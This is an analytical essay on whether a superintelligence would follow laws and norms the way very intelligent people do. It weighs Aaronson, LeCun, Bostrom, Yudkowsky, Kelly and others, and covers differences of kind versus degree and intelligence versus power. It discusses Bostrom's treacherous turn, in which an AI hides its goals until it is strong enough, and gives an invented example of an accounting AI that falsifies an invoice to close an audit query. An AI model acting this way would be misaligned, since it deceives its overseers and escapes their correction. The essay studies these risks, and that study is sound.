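# Superintelligence and very intelligent people: whether the gap would change how an AI behaves

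## The comparison between clever people and a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every domain of interest. Nobody has built one, but the question of how such a machine would treat people is about as old as the computer. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip our "feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, quote the passage and add that machines in control might not share our values.

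One answer to this worry looks at clever people. Physicists, tax lawyers and chess champions are better placed than most to do harm without getting caught, and mostly they pay their taxes, wait their turn and leave the neighbours alone. A cleverer mind still, on this view, should behave no worse. In steps:

1. Very intelligent people mostly obey laws and social norms.
2. Whatever makes them do so either comes with intelligence or survives its growth.
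3. A superintelligence would resemble a very intelligent person, with a great deal more of the same intelligence.
4. So a superintelligence would mostly obey laws and social norms too.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which combines two separate claims. One is that intelligence itself produces restraint, because people who think well see why rules matter. The other is that restraint comes from something else, such as upbringing, affection or fear of prison, and that becoming more intelligent doesn't weaken it. The second claim supports the argument only if the machine has that other source of restraint to begin with. A child gets it by growing up among people, but a machine has it only if its makers put it there or it picks it up in training, and steps 1 and 2 don't show that either will happen.

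The computer scientist Scott Aaronson comes closest to stating the argument in full in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), an essay he wrote while working on safety at OpenAI. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their means of reaching them, and he credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He treats the Second World War as a civilisation-scale test of the idea. The Allies, he says, had most of the first-rate scientists, while the professors who became Nazis were mostly mediocrities, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung explains the reasoning behind the example, which is that a smarter person should be better at reasoning and learning, including about morality.

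The wartime evidence is weaker than it looks. Several scientists on Aaronson's list, including Leo Szilard and Lise Meitner, fled Nazi rule because of their Jewish descent, so their choice of side is little evidence of how intelligence affects motives. The example is also about good aims, whereas step 1 is about obeying rules, and in Berlin in 1938 the physicists who obeyed the law were often not the ones who acted decently.

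Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is similarly unworried, but for opposite reasons. *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for Scientific American, argues that the urge to dominate is more closely correlated with testosterone than with intelligence, and that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. In a later Financial Times interview, reported by Business Insider, he gave Albert Einstein as a counterexample to the idea that the cleverest people want to rule. ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he said humans want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines would have this desire only if people hardwired it into them.

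Aaronson's and LeCun's reasons for optimism are hard to reconcile. Aaronson's argument depends on intelligence shaping motives, while LeCun's assumes that it doesn't, at least in the case of ambition. Anyone who uses both arguments has to explain why intelligence would lead to scruples but not to ambition.

Not everyone who is unworried relies on the comparison. In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan answered a list of claims from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people warning of disaster from AI. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he added that humanity isn't either, and he found this a flimsy reason for alarm. He doubted that machines would pull far ahead of people quickly. His reassurance is the kind people ordinarily have when living among others who are not especially nice, and it holds only as long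 as none of those others is much stronger than everyone else.

### What the words mean

"Intelligence" has two meanings in this argument, and they are easily confused. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to whatever ends one has. This is *instrumental intelligence*, and a burglar uses it to work out which families are away in August. *General intelligence* is the wider human ability, which includes reflecting on which ends are worth having. The burglar uses it when he asks himself whether he'll still want to be a burglar at fifty.

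When people call someone very intelligent, they often mean that the person is both good at planning and wise. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes an earlier definition of Bostrom's, from 2006, that lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence would outdo the best human brains. Readers who take intelligence to include wisdom will find step 2 much easier to accept than readers who take it to mean only planning.

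*Human-level AI* means an AI about as capable as a skilled person across most intellectual work. It could draft a contract and repair payroll software, each about as well as a professional. A *superintelligence* would be far better than the best living professionals at both tasks, and at research, negotiation and nearly everything else. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither, because it can only play chess.

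A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, as a mother wants her son to be happy. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps to reach a final goal. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but many people do, because not filing brings trouble that gets in the way of what they really want. A person can therefore keep a law faithfully for decades without caring about the law at all. Saying that an AI "wants" something means that it keeps choosing actions that bring the thing about and works around obstacles to it, and doesn't imply that it feels anything.

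### The opposing claim

Bostrom argues that we can't assume a superintelligence would have the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility or a distaste for accumulating possessions. Designers might manage to build a machine with these values, but he thinks it would probably be easier to build one whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. That machine would have no malice toward anyone, but it could use more computers, energy and raw materials, and it would have a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. It would cooperate with people as long as doing so produced the most decimals, and would turn against them as soon as it expected getting rid of them to produce more.

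*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes an AI with a kind-sounding final goal, to please its sponsor. The AI discovers that the surest way to do this is to turn the sponsor into a grinning idiot. If it is already too strong for anyone to stop, it goes ahead. If it is still weak, it may hide the idea until it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. The period of hiding complicates the comparison with clever people, because the AI's behaviour would look exactly like that of a well-disposed one.

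Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case for general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism," in the book's online supplement, predicts a machine that knows what people want but is indifferent to it, and that does strange things nobody asked for as a complicated result of its training. People would die as a side effect or because they stood in the way, not because the machine hated or misunderstood them.

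In his exchange with Caplan, Yudkowsky (2016) objected to arguments from past experience on the grounds that statistics about the billiard balls in one barrel may not hold for balls drawn from another. Every observation behind step 1 is of human brains. That is a fair reason to distrust the inference, but it doesn't tell us what other kinds of mind are like. Yudkowsky implicitly acknowledged this by listing things that would prove him wrong, such as finding that friendly machines are far easier to build than they look.

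Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips (the stock example of a worthless goal) could exist, but says that separating intelligence from good goals to that degree would take some effort. So the two camps agree about what is possible but disagree about what current methods of building AI are likely to produce.

### Three questions inside the comparison

A superintelligence's abilities might differ from ours in kind, so that more time, more people or better tools would not close the gap, or it might just think faster or in greater numbers. Aaronson concedes that Yudkowsky would press him on this point, arguing that the gap between the young mathematical genius Évariste Galois and an average school bully would look microscopic compared with the gap between a superintelligence and Galois.

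A separate question is whether anyone who thinks well enough comes to want decent things. The standard opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

An agent that follows the rules among equals might stop following them if it held a stronger position and nobody could make it comply. Position is distinct from ability, since a dull heir can command an army while a brilliant prisoner can't.

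An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Ruth, a brilliant accountant, keeps the books for a building firm. She could pay small sums to a supplier that no longer exists without any auditor noticing, but she never has. The firm replaces her with an AI. For a year the AI's books look just like hers, with the suppliers paid, the tax filed on time and nothing missing.

Suppose the AI is no cleverer than Ruth, but its training has left it with the single final goal of closing each month's accounts with no query outstanding. It files the tax return because a penalty notice would count as a query. When an auditor asks about an invoice and a proper answer would take weeks, the AI alters the invoice. Ruth could have done that just as easily, since she and the AI differ only in their goals.

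Or suppose that the AI understands tax law so deeply that a hundred accountants could not follow its reasoning in ten years, and that it cares about honest books exactly as Ruth did. The books are as honest as ever, but the owner can no longer check the work.

Suppose the AI with the single goal kept the same intelligence and the same goal, but now handled payments for ten thousand firms and the tax office, and nobody remembered how to run the system by hand. It could then stop penalty notices before anyone issued them, so it would no longer have a reason to file. Ruth's behavior in the same position would depend on why she was honest before. If she was honest only because she feared the auditor, she might change too.

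The year of clean books is consistent with all of these stories. A commenter on Caplan's post called Swami made the related argument that humans are nice to members of their own group because they depend on one another, and that an AI that did not depend on us would not need to be nice to us. If this is right, step 1 may be true of people largely because of that dependence.

### Taking the machine for a person, or for a calculator

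Anthropomorphism is the mistake of assuming that a machine's mind works like a human one. Bostrom illustrates it with the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but if you compared their brains, you might not be able to tell whose was whose. People judge how much minds differ using only human examples. Even an intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

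The argument from clever people goes wrong when it treats a physicist and a machine as similar because both are good at physics. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) reports Bostrom's complaint that we picture such machines as particularly clever maths nerds. Pessimists make the same mistake when they expect AIs to resent their unpaid labour and take revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this idea, although it would support their conclusion, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry that makes people vengeful.

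The opposite mistake, called mechanomorphism, is to assume that a machine must be cold, literal and rigid. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, told an interviewer in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, because no program could have a human player's intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and the following year he lost a match to it. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions for moves that won, and some of those moves looked inspired. It had no feeling for pawn structure or passion for the game, as Kasparov would have expected, but it could play well without them.

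In arguments about AI and rules, picturing AI as a cold calculator misleads people in two opposite ways. Some are reassured because they think a calculator has no ambitions and will obey the law if someone programs the law in. Others are afraid because they think it would have no scruples. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject a common version of this fear, in which an AI blindly carries out an order until everyone is dead, never knowing that people minded. They think a machine good enough at prediction to be that dangerous would know what its operators had meant.

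The paperclip example can encourage the same stereotype, and Aaronson makes fun of the "cold, hard code" that supposedly orders a superintelligence to maximise paperclips. He points out that ChatGPT has no goal that one can simply read off. You could say that it aims to be friendly and helpful, or to predict the next piece of text, or both, or neither. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine shows what is possible in principle and shouldn't be taken as a description of the systems that companies are building.

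Some comparisons with people may still be useful. Bostrom allows that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. In that case, the copying would explain the likeness. Deep Blue and Kasparov both made good moves, but they produced them in almost entirely different ways. To infer from Ruth's honesty that the machine at her desk is honest, one would have to know what makes Ruth honest and whether the machine has it too.

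## Whether superhuman ability would differ in kind or only in degree

How far a superintelligence could surpass people depends partly on its form, and Bostrom distinguishes three in his 2014 book. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group or system. A *quality superintelligence* thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the three forms to ways a baker might be better than another, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

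Speed and numbers are advantages of degree, because an ordinary mind could match a faster one given more time, and a larger workforce could match a crowd of machines. The dispute is therefore about whether a mind of higher quality would differ in kind. Bostrom doesn't think the three advantages would stay separate for long, because a superintelligence with any one of them could eventually develop the others. For example, a large enough group of fast but otherwise ordinary minds might invent a better kind of mind.

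### What speed and numbers would buy

Suppose an AI has exactly Ruth's ability as an accountant but thinks at 50 times her speed. In a week it does 50 weeks of thinking, or about a year's worth. If the owner runs 10,000 copies, they do nearly 10,000 person-years of thinking in that week, though none of them is cleverer than Ruth.

Hardware might allow far more than 50. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to the risks of AI, points out that signals can travel millions of times faster in a computer than in a brain, and that a machine can fill a warehouse while the birth canal limits the size of a human brain. But a machine would need to perform a million times as many operations per second to finish a computation in a millionth of the time, so signal speed shows what might be possible but is weak evidence of how fast a real system would think.

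The figure of 10,000 person-years assumes that the work can be divided among people. Auditing 10,000 separate firms can be divided almost perfectly, but tracing one fraud through a chain of shell companies can hardly be divided at all, because the investigator learns from each set of records which ones to request next. *Superintelligence 5* gives the everyday example of looking up a fact online. Someone working at ten times normal speed finishes ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one.

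The figure also holds only if no work has to wait on physical processes. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". He points out that nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A year-long drug project, for example, might involve 40 weeks of thinking and 12 weeks of waiting for cell cultures. At 50 times human speed, the thinking would take less than a week but the waiting would still take 12, so the whole project would take about 13 weeks and be only about four times faster.

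Adding minds may help less than their number suggests, even when the work can be divided. Phil Goetz, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, estimated from four lists of important advances that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He attributed the fall to how science is organised, because a field can read and absorb only so much however many people work in it. Other commenters replied that the easy discoveries are made first. One of them, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), wrote that the early, prize-winning experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires. A few years later, he wrote, a publishable paper needed a flawless stack of several materials.

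Goetz had not published his analysis, and nobody in the discussion had data that could distinguish between the two explanations. If organisation is the bottleneck, a crowd of AI copies could avoid it by passing skills to one another as files. If the remaining problems are simply harder, the copies would face the same difficulty that people do.

### Three tests, tried on a chess engine

"Different in kind" is vague until someone says what would count as evidence for it. Three tests make it more exact:

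- Understanding: does the system have thoughts that no person could follow, even with unlimited time?
- Discovery: does it make plans that no person would find without it?
- Checking: does it make plans that no person could check before having to act on them?

Only the understanding test is strict, because it gives people unlimited time, which removes any advantage of speed. A system can pass the checking test just by being fast, and it can pass the discovery test if the search would take people longer than they have.

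Chess is a good place to try the tests, because machines have been beating the best human players for decades. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so nobody wrote down the principles it plays by. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its neural network for ideas that human games seemed to lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Each player tried puzzles built around three or four of the ideas, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same ideas. The share of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move rose from 0 to 42 per cent for one player, 33 to 58 for another, 25 to 42 for a third and 38 to 44 for the last.

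Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may know things people don't, but nothing that is ultimately beyond human grasp. Their evidence is thin for such a broad conclusion. The players faced 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage and improved by only one to five puzzles, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The researchers had also kept only ideas that another AI could learn from examples, so they had probably discarded any that were hard to teach before a grandmaster saw them. The experiment makes it likely that people can learn some superhuman chess, but it doesn't show whether they can learn all of it.

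One of the positions shows how a plan can pass the discovery test and still be easy enough to understand. AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to a square it could have reached at once. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which leaves the enemy king slightly exposed. In one line of play, that weakness later allows AlphaZero to give up its queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster who tried the puzzle had moved the bishop straight to the second square, but after seeing the calculation, called AlphaZero's move clever and explained why it worked.

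Chess is a finite game, so a person with unlimited time could in principle find that move alone by working through every line. Nobody does this in a real game, and a player with three minutes left can't check a queen sacrifice whose benefit appears ten moves later. A chess engine therefore passes the discovery and checking tests under match conditions, but there is no good evidence that it passes the understanding test.

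### Predicting a stronger player

People can nevertheless predict how a game against an engine will end. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, uses Deep Blue to explain why. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. To build a program that played better than they did, its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves. They still knew it would try to win, and they could be more confident of the result than of any single move.

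To show that this is more than ignorance, Arbital describes a hypothetical second player called RandomBlue. You assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but your forecast of the result differs. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you expect to lose sooner, because the move probably has a strength you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue makes you expect to win sooner.

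In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, as long as your friend wants you to catch the flight and knows the way. A kidnapper who drives just as skillfully will take you somewhere else, and you may not notice until late in the journey.

The owner of the building firm is in the passenger's position. If he knows that the AI cares about keeping honest books, he can rely on them without following every entry, and the cleverer the AI is, the safer that is. But if he is wrong about its goal, its cleverness makes a bad result more likely. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the goal of winning, so they knew what to expect.

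Another reason chess is an easy case for people is that both players know all the rules, so a person who sees the engine's move at least knows what it does. The entry on *strong uncontainability* describes a harder situation. Someone from the tenth century who was asked how to cool a house might suggest building it somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. They would not think of air conditioning, and they would not recognise it as an answer even if they saw the blueprint, because it relies on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that they don't know.

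A patient teacher could explain those facts to people in the tenth century, however, so the air conditioner passes the discovery and checking tests but fails the understanding test. The entry leaves open whether a superintelligence might have methods that nobody could explain to us even afterwards, as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. It does note that some surprises are unlikely at any level of intelligence. For example, people know enough chemistry to be fairly sure that no mind will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

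### Chimpanzees, people and Einstein

People who expect a difference in kind rely mainly on the comparison with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky usually makes the point about Galois and the school bully by placing the village idiot and Einstein on a scale of intelligence. If the scale also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost at the same point. Scott Alexander writes in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) that evolution took about fifty million years, and major changes to several brain structures, to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, but only about five million years and very minor changes to get from chimpanzees to humans. He adds that getting from an average person to Einstein took no evolution, since people like Einstein turn up through ordinary variation.

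Alexander then draws a scale with chimpanzees at 60, the village idiot at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. If machines climb this scale steadily, they will take a long time to reach the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once. The numbers are made up, as Alexander says of a similar scale in the same passage, so they illustrate his view but aren't evidence for it.

They also cause trouble for a later step in his argument. The FAQ says that superintelligences would be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot, and suggests that they might therefore have the kind of advantage over us that we have over lions. On Alexander's own scale, Einstein is only ten points above the village idiot, so this superintelligence would stand at 110. Even chimpanzees are thirty points below the village idiot, and lions presumably stand lower still. To be to us as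 we are to lions, a machine would need a much bigger lead than the FAQ has given it. (It would also need the means to use that lead, which is a question about power.)

In biology, a small physical change once produced a very large change in what brains could do. So an engineer who makes a seemingly small change to an AI can't assume its abilities will change only a little.

The gap between animals and humans looks like a difference in kind because teaching doesn't close it. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala explains that Bostrom's examples of differences in the quality of intelligence work this way. Animals don't reach human abilities even with intensive training, because they can't use what they observe to work out which actions would succeed. But the history of life contains only one step of this size, from an ape to something that does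 physics, and we can't tell from one step whether there is another above it.

### How much of the gap is culture

A person left alone from birth would invent little. Much of an engineer's advantage over a chimpanzee comes from what earlier engineers discovered, and some evidence suggests that the human advantage begins with learning from others.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause and effect. On social tasks, such as copying a solution someone had just demonstrated, they got about twice as many right as either kind of ape. The researchers took this as evidence that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills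 help them develop their other cognitive skills.

People in the tenth century had brains like ours, but air conditioning would still have baffled them. If accumulated knowledge can make that much difference between people with the same brains, it may also explain part of the gap between people and chimpanzees, which makes that gap weaker evidence about brains than it first appears.

Matching a chimpanzee at two and a half is weak evidence of how a person will reason at thirty. The ability to absorb a culture is also itself a difference between brains, since chimpanzees raised in human homes don't acquire skills such as engineering. Bostrom adds that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond those of other animals, even though they belong to no great civilisation.

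If people got ahead of chimpanzees mostly through culture, by pooling knowledge, machines might get ahead of people by pooling it better. A language model learns from an enormous store of human writing before anyone uses it, and its copies can share what they know more easily than people can. AISafety.info suggests thinking of an advanced AI more as a hive of thousands or millions of geniuses than as a single one. This collective advantage would be a difference of degree, but it could be very large.

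### Whether a person could understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), denies that any mind could surpass ours in the way ours surpasses a chimpanzee's. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the same steps, so no machine can compute anything that a person in principle could not. Deutsch also argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to create and understand any explanation that anything could understand. On his view, people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, and minds above it differ only in speed and memory, both of which people can add to by using computers.

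If Deutsch is right, no system could ever pass the understanding test. Kelly is very sceptical of superintelligence, but gives a good reason to doubt that this matters much. The theorem about computers assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer or person has. Two systems that are equivalent in theory may therefore differ in what they can do with limited time and memory.

Carrying out the steps of a thought is also different from understanding it. Someone who worked through all the arithmetic in AlphaZero's network by hand would arrive at its next move but know no more about chess than before. *Strong uncontainability* sets this kind of simulation aside as trivial. Deutsch's case therefore has to rest on his claim about explanation, which the theorem doesn't prove.

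The best support for the view that superhuman ability would differ only in degree is that people have so far managed to understand relativity, quantum mechanics and much else that their ancestors could not have imagined, usually by breaking it into pieces small enough to learn. But this record includes only the explanations people have found, so any that no human could grasp would be missing from it. The disagreement is therefore about whether every explanation can be broken into pieces that a person can understand, and nobody knows how to test that except by encountering one that can't.

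The 10,000 fast copies would produce nearly 10,000 person-years of reasoning in a week, which 10,000 human reviewers would need about a year to retrace. Even if Deutsch is right and every step is intelligible, the owner who has to approve the plan on Friday would still be approving something he had not understood.

### Many kinds of intelligence, and limits to all of them

Kelly objects for a different reason: he thinks intelligence has no single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects AIs to think differently from us and beat us in many ways, but he doesn't expect any one machine to do everything better, because engineering involves trade-offs and specialists outperform generalists.

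Kelly is right that animals can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and anyone who uses Alexander's scale should remember that. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't need a single scale. A machine that far outdid the best people in nearly every field would meet it, even if no one knew how to combine its abilities into one score. Similarly, we can't rank a sprinter against a weightlifter, but someone who beats both at their own events is the best athlete of the three. Kelly's argument about trade-offs is more serious, but one system can contain many specialists or call on them as tools, and Kelly himself expects people to combine different kinds of machine thinking into larger wholes.

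Kelly also asks how we know that humans aren't already close to the limit of intelligence. Sotala considers a more precise version of this worry. Small errors in a forecast grow with time, so predicting the weather, or a society, further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. Past some point, extra intelligence helps little. Sotala accepts that these limits are real but says they don't show that humans are near the limit. Limits on forecasting also apply to every forecaster, so a machine that can't predict next year's markets may still predict next week's better than its competitors do.

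Games give some evidence on how the range of human ability compares with what lies above it. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that collects historical data on AI progress, measured how long machines took to cross that range. They took over 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play in Go, and about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level in the computer game StarCraft. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), chess programs reached beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all and then took about 49 years to become superhuman. In image classification, machines took only 3 years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

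Machines took half a century to progress from the level of a weak human player to that of the best one. This counts against Alexander's scale, which places the village idiot and Einstein close together. Alexander later found the evidence convincing.

The slow climb of game-playing programs through the human range is better evidence of how quickly machines cross that range than of what happens afterwards. Chess programs kept improving after they caught up with the world champion, and AI Impacts counts about 11 years from superhuman play to the highest level it records. The slow climb also reflects the computers and methods available at the time, and a field with faster chips and far more money might cover the same distance sooner. The games show that the human range can be wide, but not that its upper end is near the limit of what is possible.

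### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

AI's recent progress in mathematics has been much faster than its progress in chess was. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. QbitAI's September 2026 report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* gives OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a score of 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. Mathematicians wrote those problems and knew the answers, so a nearly perfect score shows only that Astra matches specialists.

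In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts are only weak evidence that a model can discover what humans could not, because people might have proved the same theorems in time. They are more relevant to whether humans can check a model's work. Referees would need a long time to get through them all, and OpenAI warns that some of the results could contain errors.

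Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. A computer can confirm that a Lean proof is sound even if no person has yet understood it, so in mathematics a better tool narrows the gap between what an AI can produce and what people can check. No such tool exists for a business plan or a set of accounts, where the facts in dispute lie outside the document.

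ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve without special knowledge. In March 2026 the best leading AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. The foundation's September post, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model has available as it works. The standard figure is fairer for comparing models. Still, if better tools can close most of the gap between people and AI on this test, people's lead was a difference of degree.

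A third measure is the length of task a system can manage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no measure of AI's output that was growing exponentially. METR's measure has since doubled every few months. But it uses tasks that people can finish, and a model that fails half the time at two days' work is not yet reliable.

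Strong scores on well-defined tasks don't guarantee good judgement on open-ended ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since.

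None of these results shows a thought that no person could follow. The systems can do specialist mathematics, but they lose to ordinary people at some unfamiliar games unless they have the right software around them, and they can carry out a research project without producing research that experts accept. This unevenness looks more like Kelly's many dimensions than Alexander's single scale. It also changes quickly. The weakness that stood out on ARC-AGI-3 in March had mostly gone by September.

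## How much power greater intelligence would bring

Intelligence, in the sense of skill at prediction and planning, is a property of a mind, while power, the ability to get one's way against resistance, depends on how everyone else responds. An AI that was better than every human accountant still couldn't pay an invoice if the bank refused to take orders from it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replace "intelligence" with capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They base much of their case against fears of superintelligence on this distinction. They expect AI to become far more capable than it is today, but they also expect people and organisations to stay in control of it, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it.

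People who think a superintelligence would be powerful usually reason in three steps:

1. A more intelligent agent predicts and plans better.
2. Better prediction and planning bring it more resources and influence.
3. Its resources and influence grow into a lead that nobody else can counter.

Very intelligent people live among others who can make them comply. If any step of this argument fails, a superintelligence might also have to comply, whatever it would do if no one could stop it.

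### Planning when others push back

Step 1 is true almost by definition, but it leaves open how much better than people a planner could be. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls this room for improvement "headroom" and argues that it varies widely between tasks. For example, no machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses. She suggests that forks are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be.

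Greater intelligence has more room to improve results in contests, where a small edge over an opponent can decide the outcome, and people win power mostly in contests. But opponents also adapt. Grace imagines buyers soon becoming more resistant to better advertisements, and brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defenders.

Other people are also hard to predict. In The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), Adam Elkus borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word "friction" for everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out. One of his examples is the invasion of Ukraine, which Vladimir Putin planned almost alone, while his informants, spies and officers each told their superiors what they wanted to hear. Another is a group of Uber and Lyft drivers who were managed by software and worked together to trick it into raising prices. Elkus complains that in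 stories of AI takeover, only the humans face friction.

Elkus admits that none of this decisively refutes those stories. Putin's failure was largely a failure of prediction, so it is an odd example to use against the value of predicting well. The drivers are a better example. Once they understood how the system worked, they changed their behaviour and beat it, even though it had far more data than they did. A more capable system might have detected what they were doing, but they would then have had a reason to try something else.

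Most ambitious plans require building or testing something, which takes time however fast an agent thinks. An agent that wanted its own power station, for example, would have to wait for the concrete to set. Such delays matter even more in a struggle for power than in science, because they give other people time to notice and object.

### Whether the cleverest people are the most powerful

If better planning reliably brought resources and influence, the cleverest people should run most large organisations. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, examined this with records of 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978. Military service was compulsory, so nearly every man took the army's tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding at 18. Psychologists also interviewed each man and graded qualities such as persistence, emotional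 stability and willingness to take responsibility. About 26,000 of the men later ran companies.

The median chief executive of a company with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) had done better than 83 per cent of the men on the intelligence tests and better than 92 per cent in the interview, but he earned more than 99.9 per cent of them. Intelligence, interview grade and height together explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that these executives received.

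Intelligence helps, since executives scored well above average and those with bigger firms scored higher, but it was far from enough to make someone a chief executive. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues have considered the explanation that many of the cleverest people don't want the pressure of the job. That can be at most part of the reason, because for every large-company chief executive, Adams and colleagues found more than 100 men in lower management whose combination of traits was at least as good as the median chief executive's.

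Grace gives evidence that greater intelligence may bring only limited power. People with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also points out that elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them.

The usual reply is that people are too much alike for such comparisons to show much. If the human range is narrow, the effect of intelligence would be hard to see among Swedish managers even if intelligence mattered enormously. Grace answers that the human range is often wide. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart. She estimates the gap between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800 points, based on guesses from an online forum.

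Chess ratings are weak support for her answer, because much of the gap between a champion and a beginner comes from practice rather than general intelligence. The Swedish data can't show what very rare ability brings, let alone ability that no human has, because the army's nine-grade scale put roughly the top 4 per cent of men into one grade.

### Shared knowledge and a place in society

People who expect a superintelligence to be powerful often give humans' dominance over stronger and faster animals as their main example. Grace thinks the example is misleading, because humans became powerful by sharing discoveries and accumulating them over generations. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average man in modern America who can order drinks from across the ocean.

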